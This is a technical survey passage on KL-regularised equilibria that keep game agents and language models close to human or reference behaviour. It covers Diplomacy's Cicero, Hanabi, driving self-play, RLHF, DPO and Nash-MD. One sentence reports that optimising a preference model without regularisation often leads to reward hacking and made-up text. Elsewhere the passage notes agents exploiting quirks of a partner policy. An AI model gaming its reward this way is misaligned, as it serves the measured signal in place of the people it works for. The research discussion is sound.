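Straka and colleagues still regularised training. They used PPO with an entropy bonus whose weight fell over time, so they too lowered the temperature towards zero. PPO's limit on how far each update can change an action's probability served as a step penalty. Adding an explicit KL penalty towards the previous policy would have turned the method into magnetic mirror descent, but they found training stable without it. They also tried several hand-written reference policies in place of the uniform one and saw no improvement.

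Sokota and colleagues found the details of the schedules crucial, but Straka and colleagues got similar playing strength from three combinations of linear and power-law schedules. They suspect that the range over which a setting falls matters more than the shape of the curve. They ran each combination only once. All three included a falling entropy bonus, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a constant bonus or none.

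Like Ataraxos, the agent plays with a moving average of its network weights. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was stronger than the current one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. The average had no influence on training here, whereas EMAgnet trains the learner towards such an average. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it smooths out abrupt changes and retains responses to opponents that the current network no longer faces.

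## Why train an agent to stay close to human play?

Stratego programs can learn without human games because a Nash equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold when players share some interests. An agent can then play its part of an equilibrium and still do badly if its partners are playing a different one.

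### Self-play can learn the wrong convention

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Suppose two drivers each receive a reward of 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. The game has one equilibrium where both keep left and another where both keep right, and self-play may reach either. An agent that learns to keep left drives safely with copies of itself but crashes into human drivers in a country where people keep right.

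A reference policy that imitates people can solve this, but an entropy bonus doesn't, because it treats both sides of the road alike. If people keep right 90% of the time and the weight on the KL penalty is 0.5, the game has only one regularised equilibrium, in which both drivers keep right 98% of the time. The weight has to be large enough, because below about 0.18 a second equilibrium appears in which both drivers mostly keep left.

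Language is the clearest example of a convention, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Agents that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The test case, Diplomacy, is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at once. Units can support another player's units, so players need allies, although only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier self-play program, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with people in the full seven-player game.

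### piKL-hedge

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL-hedge that searches for a regularised equilibrium near human play. They first train a reference policy ρ to imitate human games. Each player i then maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ),

its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from human play. Here λ is the temperature itself, not its inverse as in economics.

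The method builds on hedge, another name for multiplicative weights, and repeats these steps:

1. For each of its actions a, a player computes Q(a), the average payoff that a would have earned against the others' moves in the t rounds so far.
2. It sets its next policy proportional to exp((Q(a) + λ log ρ(a))/(λ + 1/(ηt))), where η is the step size.
3. All players draw actions from their policies, and the next round begins.

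The term 1/(ηt) shrinks with each round, so the policy approaches the form ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). If λ is zero, the reference policy drops out and the method is ordinary hedge. If λ is infinite, the player imitates people. With a uniform reference policy, the method leads towards the ordinary soft equilibrium.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in any game, the average policy over all rounds eventually has a KL divergence of at most D/λ from the reference policy ρ, where D is an upper bound on the payoffs. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games this average policy is close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to λ. The error can be large if people rarely play some good action. A player gains at most λ log(1/ρ(a)) by switching to action a, and this bound is 6.9λ for an action that people choose once in a thousand games.

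The second result doesn't apply to a game like Diplomacy, which has seven players with partly shared interests. The method still guarantees that no player could have done much better, after counting the penalty, by sticking to one policy throughout. The players' joint play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game, which may have many such equilibria.

### Strength and similarity to people

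Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy. On each turn, their program selected up to 30 actions for each player, taking those with the highest probability under the imitation policy. It estimated the results with a value network trained on human games and ran piKL-hedge on the resulting payoffs. They measured how well the program predicted individual orders in 226 human games set aside for validation. To measure its strength, they had it play 700 games at each setting against six copies of the imitation policy.

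At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted them less well, but still about 6% better than search without a penalty, and it scored about 5% higher than that search. A little regularisation therefore seemed to make the program both more human and stronger, though the evidence for extra strength is thin. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the regularised one averaged 32.9% and a similar unregularised one 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The unregularised program also chose only among actions that people were likely to take, so unrestricted search might depart further from human play than this experiment shows.

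For chess and Go, they used AlphaZero's tree search, which Grill and colleagues had shown already contains a KL penalty. They replaced the self-taught policy with one that imitates people and varied the constant c that sets the penalty's weight. In chess, search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100. In Go, the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional games. With some of the settings that improved prediction, search also won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy.

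These accuracy gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. They suggest that imitation alone misses some of the planning that strong players do. The gain is larger for stronger players, which fits this explanation.

### A different λ for each player

With a single λ, the agent has to use the same value to predict other people and to choose its own moves. A high value gives good predictions, but it also makes the agent copy people's weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two uses in an extension called distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. In each round of the search, every player draws a λ from a distribution that represents uncertainty about how closely that player follows human habits. When the search ends, the agent chooses its own move with a low λ.

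For most turns, the four values of λ were 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, all equally likely, and the agent used 0.0001 for itself. Suppose one action is worth 0.01 more than another, but people choose it a tenth as often. A player takes the better action 10% of the time with λ = 0.1, 21% of the time with λ = 0.01, and almost always with the two lowest values. The agent therefore predicts that others will take the better action about 58% of the time, and takes it almost every time itself. On the first turn, it used higher values to make its openings varied and more like people's.

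Bakhtin and colleagues also used the method in training. In each position of a self-play game, the search computed a regularised equilibrium, and the policy network learned to match it. The value network learned what each position is worth when the play that follows is both strong and human-like. The human reference policy stayed fixed throughout. Without the penalty for departing from that policy, the program got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, even when self-play started from a human policy.

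Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. For comparison, the tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which was trained to respond as well as possible to the imitation policy. The table ranks the 43 participants with at least five games by Elo rating.

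| Participant | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large and supports the case for human data. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error, so the tournament doesn't establish that a regularised equilibrium beats a best response to imitated play. Games among programs give clearer evidence. In a mixed population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point.

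### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, a program that Meta entered in an online league in 2022. Cicero combined a language model with piKL, which had several jobs:

- It predicted the other players' moves. The reference policy took the conversation into account, so a promise changed the prediction. In one example, Cicero expected England to retreat 85% of the time after England agreed to, and to attack about 90% of the time after a hostile reply.
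- It chose Cicero's own move, with λ = 0.003. At that weight, an action that people choose a tenth as often as another must be worth at least 0.007 more.
- It kept self-play close to human play while Cicero learned the value of positions.
- It helped to filter messages, by estimating how each one would change the others' moves.

The language model then wrote messages consistent with the chosen moves. Cicero had no separate lie detector. If a player would benefit enough from breaking a promise, the payoff term in piKL raised the predicted probability of betrayal.

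Over 40 games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents weren't told they were playing against a program.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) independently tested Cicero with players who knew that programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 of 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all players had been equally strong. A comparison by country is more convincing, because Cicero ended with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries.

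Cicero's negotiating contributed much less than its planning. People adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero tried to talk them into, compared with 21.1% when another person tried. In games among copies of Cicero, exchanging meaningful rather than random messages about moves added 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's results are therefore mainly evidence for its planning, including piKL, and only weak evidence that it had learned to negotiate.

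*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later fine-tuned a language model to play without talking, using the piKL policy as the target. One action can combine orders for up to 34 units, so the model chooses the orders one unit at a time. The value of each order is a log-sum-exp over the orders still to come, as in the soft Bellman recursion, so the separate choices together give the piKL policy for whole actions.

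Without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0% in a pool of programs and Cicero averaged 20.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, based partly on inferring Cicero's data from its computing use. The comparison also excludes the language model's earlier training and the human games used to develop the older program that generated DipLLM's data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose language models can now complete full games with negotiation without special training, but this is much easier than beating experienced players.

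### Hanabi with human partners

In Hanabi, two players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a score of up to 25. They can give only a few hints, so to do well they must interpret them the same way. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL to generate simulated partners of different skill levels from a policy that imitates people. They trained an agent to cooperate with those partners, with a small penalty for unusual moves, and added regularised search during play.

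The rival agent was trained to respond to the imitation policy, without a penalty. It averaged 23.2 points when paired with that policy, which scores only 19.7 with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to exploit quirks of the policy that human partners don't share.

The regularised agent averaged 17.2 points when paired with 56 people of mixed ability, and the rival agent averaged 16.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Human experts paired with the same people averaged 14.5. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the regularised agent and 21.2 with the rival, and achieved perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games respectively. The p-values for these two differences were 0.097 and 0.058, so the regularised agent's advantage is plausible but not established.

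### Driving

Driving simulators are a natural place to use the method because self-driving cars have to share the road with people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained agents by self-play, using PPO with a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. The agents were rewarded only for reaching their destinations. In new traffic scenes where all other vehicles replayed recorded human driving, the penalty reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7%. In the training scenes, a penalty weight of 0.06 brought the agents' paths 60% closer to the human ones and lowered the share of agents reaching their goal by about 1%.

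*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large model of human traffic as the reference policy instead. Its small agents scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the large model. They ran about ten times as fast as the large model.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human driving data the reference policy needs. They trained each agent for 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and tested it on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. They counted a collision as at-fault if the agent caused it.

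| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

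Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference to them. The penalty also made crashes less severe. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Agents trained without the penalty rushed to their destinations and squeezed through narrow gaps, while those trained with it kept their distance and gave way.

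However, agents trained with the penalty left the road about twice as often as those trained without it. With only 10 minutes of human data, total collisions also rose. The amount of human data is somewhat understated, because the simulator's starting positions and destinations also came from recorded traffic. The replayed drivers can't react to the agent, so the test covers only part of coordinating with people. In the 200 most difficult scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

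### Mistakes, tuning and missing data

A reference policy copies people's mistakes along with their conventions. Training with the penalty corrects mistakes more reliably when they lose more reward. Suppose people choose equally often between a good action and one worth 0.05 less. At λ = 0.01, the agent makes the mistake less than 1% of the time, but at λ = 0.1 it still does so 38% of the time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's driving results show this kind of correction. Replaying the recorded human actions in their simulator took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time, but the trained agents left it only 2–4% of the time. Training corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the reward, so a habit that annoys other drivers without causing a crash would remain.

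Like any temperature, λ has to suit the scale of the payoffs, but it also depends on the purpose. Hu and colleagues used values from 1 to 10 to imitate Hanabi players and 0.1 to train their partner, while Cicero chose its moves with 0.003. Drawing λ from a distribution makes the agent less dependent on one value, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how sensitive their results are to the quality of the reference policy. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which uses regularised learning to build stand-ins for human Hanabi players, calls for a better theoretical understanding of why the method works.

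Human data may also be scarce or come from people who play differently from the agent's partners. Hu and colleagues trained on about 240,000 Hanabi games from one website, and they say the need for such data is their method's main limitation. Experts mostly play outside that website and have their own conventions. In the first experiment, experts averaged 23.1 points with other experts but 19.3 with the regularised agent.

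One alternative is to write the conventions into the reward, but a driving system called GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned reward terms to do this. Another is to borrow a reference policy learned in a city where human data exists. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains agents by self-play in a new city and penalizes them for departing from such a policy. This avoids collecting new demonstrations, but the penalty favors the wrong behavior wherever the two cities' conventions differ.

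## How are regularised equilibria used to train language models?

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and it generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate text, then adjust it to produce responses people prefer. A KL penalty usually keeps the adjusted model close to the model trained by imitation, much as it keeps Diplomacy and driving agents close to human behaviour.

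### Training on a learned reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy π_ref.
2. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit a reward r to their choices.
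3. Train the model, usually with PPO, to maximise its expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref).

The weight β is the temperature τ of earlier sections. Stage 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). By the formula for reference policies, the target in stage 3 is, for each prompt,

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

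Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. The difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and β = 0.1, the target policy gives A 98% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

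r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over all possible responses, so it is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, DPO adjusts the policy to reduce

−log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

In the example, the average loss is lowest when σ(…) equals 0.6 for A over B, which again means giving A 98% of the time. Observers use the same inversion to infer rewards from softmax behaviour, and it again determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and dialogue.

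### When no single reward fits

A group can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to three people ranking three responses. The first person ranks them Z > X > Y, the second Y > Z > X, and the third X > Y > Z. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward function r can reproduce these majority preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X).

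The best-fitting reward then depends on how often each response appears in the comparison data. If all three appear equally often, they get equal rewards. If half of the sampled responses are X, a quarter are Y and a quarter are Z, Z gets the highest reward because people usually prefer it to X, the most common response. A preference model avoids this problem by taking both responses as input and estimating the probability that people prefer one to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this estimate doesn't depend on how often each response was sampled.

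Maximising reward and maximising preference can also favour different policies when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a policy must use the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing only those two earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But people prefer the third response to the mixture slightly more than half the time. The second response's large reward raises the mixture's average a lot, but it has a limited effect on how often the mixture is preferred, because a response can win at most 100% of its comparisons.

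### The preference game

In Nash learning from human feedback, two players each choose a policy. Each player's payoff is the probability P(π ≻ π′) that people prefer a response from its policy π to one from the other player's policy π′. The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. In the circular example, the only Nash equilibrium gives each response a third of the time.

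Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

The penalties make each player's best reply unique, so the earlier argument for zero-sum games shows that there is exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy in it, because the game treats them alike. It satisfies

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

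where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. This is a soft equilibrium with a reference policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that several later methods aim for the same solution.

### What happens to a 60% majority

In the earlier prompt, 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Against a policy that gives A with probability a, A wins with probability 0.6 − 0.1a and B wins with probability 0.5 − 0.1a. A's advantage is 0.1 whatever the opponent does, so the Nash policy always gives A when there is no penalty. Adding a penalty makes the odds of A equal to the reference odds multiplied by exp(0.1/β).

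| Probability of giving A | Even reference | Reference gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Preference game, β = 0.1 | 73% | 23% |
| Preference game, β = 0.008 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Learned reward, β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

The last row differs from the second because a 60% majority corresponds to a margin of 0.41 in reward but only 0.1 in win rate, so the same β is about four times as strong in the preference game.

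At β = 0.1, the starting model affects the result more than the majority's preference does. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, the trained model still mostly gives B, even though most people prefer A. A overtakes B only when β falls below about 0.046. Rarer responses need a much smaller β. At β = 0.008, the value in the experiment below, the trained model would give a response only 21% of the time if the starting model gave it once in a million attempts, even though 60% of people prefer it.

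The penalty doesn't represent minority views either. With an even reference policy, B's share is 27%, though 40% of people prefer it, because the share depends on β and the starting model as well as on people's preferences. At β = 0.25, the model would give A about 60% of the time, matching the population, but it would give a response with 90% support only 83% of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution can reflect diverse preferences better than a reward. In one version of their example, 30% of people prefer Y to X, 35% prefer X to Z, and 35% prefer Z to Y, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The Nash policy chooses X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%, while a strict reward maximiser always chooses X. But their comparison leaves out the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. The contrast is smaller with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, where the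 reward-trained policy would choose X 56% of the time, Y 15% and Z 29%.

The Nash policy mixes here because the preferences are circular. If one response beats every other by a majority, however narrow, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, mention a result linking the unpenalised policy to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses winners at random when majorities are circular.

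Horwitz and colleagues object that a win rate is an average, so a response that some people love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that almost everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that the new game still has a single equilibrium that both players share. They report that their models were safer, with no statistically significant drop in win rates.

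### Nash-MD

To find the regularised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent. With step size η, each update works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy, giving each response a weight of π(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ), and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Call the result the mixed policy.
2. Estimate how often each response would beat a response from the mixed policy.
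3. Multiply each response's probability under the mixed policy by exp(η × win rate) and rescale again.

In the 60/40 example with an even reference policy, η = 1 and β = 0.1, the first three updates raise the probability of A from 50% to 52.5%, then 54.7%, then 56.7%. It eventually settles at 73%.

Ordinary mirror descent on the same game differs only in step 2, where the opponent is the current policy. Playing against the mixed policy gives Nash-MD last-iterate convergence. With step sizes that shrink over time, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). To guarantee a divergence below 0.01, Nash-MD needs about 80,000 updates at β = 0.1 and about 12.5 million at β = 0.008.

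Training can't update a language model's probability for every response separately, so the practical version uses policy gradients. It samples one response from the current model and another from a mixture of the current and starting models, and a preference model compares them. If the first is likely to win, training makes it more probable, with a correction for the KL penalty. To sample from the mixture, the practical version combines the two models' scores for each next token. This differs slightly from mixing the probabilities of whole responses, and Munos and colleagues left studying the difference to future work.

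### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model's predictions matched people's choices about 78% of the time and the reward model's about 76%. They then trained a smaller language model for 10,000 steps with each method and used PaLM 2, a much larger model, to judge the summaries. The mixing weight is the starting model's share in the opponent.

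| Training method | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (mixing weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Playing only the starting model (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

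Each figure has a sampling margin of error of at most 2.3 points, so the best Nash-MD model did beat the RLHF model, according to the judge. But as the mixing weight grows, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which suggests that chance in training also matters. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either approach is better, since the two rely on different learned models.

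The models trained mostly against the starting model did badly against all other opponents. Munos and colleagues suspect that the most extreme one overfitted, learning to produce responses that the preference model ranks above those of one particular opponent.

### Later algorithms

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) approximates mirror descent with a loss similar to DPO's. In each round, it samples pairs of responses from the current model, labels the better one in each pair, and fits the next model to the mirror-descent update by least squares. The loss compares two responses at a time, so the normalising sum over all responses cancels, and INPO doesn't need to estimate each response's win rate.

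*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a constructed game to show a drawback of sampling from the current model. If the starting model almost never gives an important response, INPO doesn't learn about it, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, the paper's theorem implies that INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being far from the equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples. At β = 0.1, the theorem gives almost no useful bound.

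To remedy this, Nan and colleagues train a second policy to look for opponents the learner knows too little about, and collect comparisons with that policy's responses. They report that a practical version outperformed existing RLHF and Nash methods on several benchmarks when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute. This supports the case for exploration but not for the Nash objective itself, since some of the methods it outperformed also had that objective.

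Other researchers want to reach the Nash equilibrium of the original preference game. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), a proximal-point method, does this by solving a regularised game, making the solution the new reference policy and repeating, as R-NaD does in Stratego. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and β = 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds of A by e, so its probability rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94%. The influence of the starting model disappears over repeated rounds, so β does not need to be small.

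Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) keeps the reference policy fixed and takes a trial step before each real one, like the predictive updates described earlier. Chen and colleagues compare the guarantees of these methods with those of optimistic multiplicative weights and of SPPO, a self-play method based on win rates. In the table, δ is the target exploitability, and the step counts in the first three rows omit logarithmic factors.

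| Method | Steps needed | Policy with the guarantee | Each update is a single gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average | No |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Current | No |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Current | Yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ), with constants that depend on the game | Current | Yes |

If an update isn't a single gradient step, the program has to solve a separate training problem for each update, and stopping that training early adds error. The guarantee in the last row doesn't cover the 60/40 example, where no equilibrium uses B. That example is still easy, because without a penalty every update raises the log-odds of A by the same amount.

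### Is the penalty a safeguard or a bias?

Chen and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a source of unavoidable bias. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the model never gives A more than 73% of the time, no matter how accurate the preference model is or how long training lasts. A model that always gives A would win 52.7% of comparisons against it.

Others see the penalty as protection against errors in the preference model. Munos and colleagues expect the preference model to be most accurate on responses like the starting model's, and Rafailov and colleagues say the same of reward models. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, warn that maximising a measured preference without regularisation often leads to reward hacking, less varied responses and made-up text.

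The 60/40 example suggests that both sides can be right. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time, but the preference model predicts that they prefer B 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the trained model always gives B, and a rival that always gives A wins 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the rival wins 57.3% of the time. The penalty therefore lowers the rival's win rate by 2.7 points when the preference model is wrong, but raises it by the same amount when the preference model is right, so it helps on average only if the preference model is more likely to be wrong than right.

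The balance changes if the starting model is accurate. If it gives A 90% of the time, the penalty saves 7.7 points when the preference model is wrong and costs only 0.4 when it is right. If it gives A 10% of the time, the penalty saves only 0.4 points when the preference model is wrong and costs 7.7 when it is right. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on how much one trusts the starting model compared with the preference model, which can vary by prompt.

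Theoretical results also support the safeguard. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their model of preferences, the bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks with the square of the estimation error. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset usually lower the estimated value of actions that the data rarely cover. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty alone is enough, and that the error in a regularised Nash equilibrium falls like 1/n with n samples instead of 1/√n.

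Both results measure error in the regularised game, so they exclude the bias that Chen and colleagues object to. The guarantees also weaken as the penalty shrinks. Chen and Zhang's bound contains the factor exp(m/β) for m players, which is about 485 million for two players at β = 0.1. The faster rate may therefore require an impractical amount of data.

Another option is to model the uncertainty directly. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) are concerned with policies that rely on narrow majorities, which a small error in the data could reverse. In their game, the opponent chooses both a rival policy and the least favourable preferences that are still close to the estimate. Suppose A's estimated support is 60%, but anything from 45% to 74% is plausible. Without the KL penalty, the most robust policy gives A 83% of the time. If the plausible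 range stayed above 50%, that policy would always give A.

This hedging depends on the evidence about each comparison, whereas a fixed KL penalty has the same strength however much data there is. In a summarisation test, language-model judges preferred the robust method to Nash-MD in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say their experiments illustrate the method but do not test its guarantees.

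### Finding an equilibrium at answer time

All these methods change the model's weights, which outsiders can't do with models that they can reach only through a company's interface. Hosseini and colleagues compute an equilibrium separately for each prompt, using only sampled responses. Their Best-of-Nash method has four steps:

1. Sample N responses from the model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair.
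3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table by linear programming.
4. Draw the final answer from that equilibrium.

In the 60/40 example, the method returns A whenever A is among the samples. If the model produces A 10% of the time, the method returns A 57% of the time with 8 samples and 96% of the time with 30. The number of samples therefore limits how far the method departs from the starting model, as β does in training. With 30 samples, a single answer requires 435 comparisons.

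A faster version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates and returns the average policy. Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on three preference datasets. Both did much better than the starting model, and on the Reddit summaries they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

The theoretical guarantee is less useful for free text. It bounds the exploitability of Best-of-Nash by 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. For two responses with probabilities of 10% and 90%, C is 10, so an error of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.6. For long texts, C is so large that the bound is uninformative. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

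The consensus game, which Athul Paul Jacob and other researchers proposed in 2023, finds an equilibrium at answer time for questions that have right and wrong answers. A generator receives a private instruction to give a correct or incorrect answer, and a discriminator guesses the instruction from the answer. Both players score if the guess is right. They could succeed with an arbitrary code, such as swapping the meanings of "correct" and "incorrect", so a penalty keeps each player near the language model's original probabilities. The equilibrium favours answers that the model tends both to produce and to classify as correct.

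### Coordinating several language models

Some systems divide a task among several language models, such as a planner, a solver and a checker. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these systems are often unstable because there are several reasonable ways to cooperate and nothing selects one. One model may start dividing up the work while another expects a debate.

The solution is a soft equilibrium in which each agent has its own temperature, which can vary with the situation. If the regularisation is strong enough compared with the agents' influence on one another, this equilibrium is unique and mirror descent converges to it at a linear rate. The same kind of condition makes the soft equilibrium in Chicken unique at high temperatures.

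A unique equilibrium may not be useful. For the two drivers choosing a side of the road, a plain entropy bonus makes the soft equilibrium unique at temperatures above 1/2, but each driver then chooses at random and they match only half the time. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for large language models, and use it mainly to guide design and stability measurements.

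Xie and colleagues built two versions of DICE. DICE-PC learns how to prompt the models without changing them, while DICE-FT fine-tunes a small number of parameters. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than other prompting methods, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than other fine-tuning methods. These averages compare complete systems, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from selecting an equilibrium. Xie and colleagues also tested the methods on active information gathering and multi-agent coordination, and report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost across all eleven benchmarks.

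### Use in deployed models

KL-regularised training on human feedback, which OpenAI popularised with ChatGPT in 2022, is well established in deployed assistants. The evidence for preference games comes from research models, such as the small summarisation models of Munos and colleagues and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model of Nan and colleagues. Many of these experiments use language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer. It is unclear whether any company trains a deployed assistant towards the equilibrium of a preference game.
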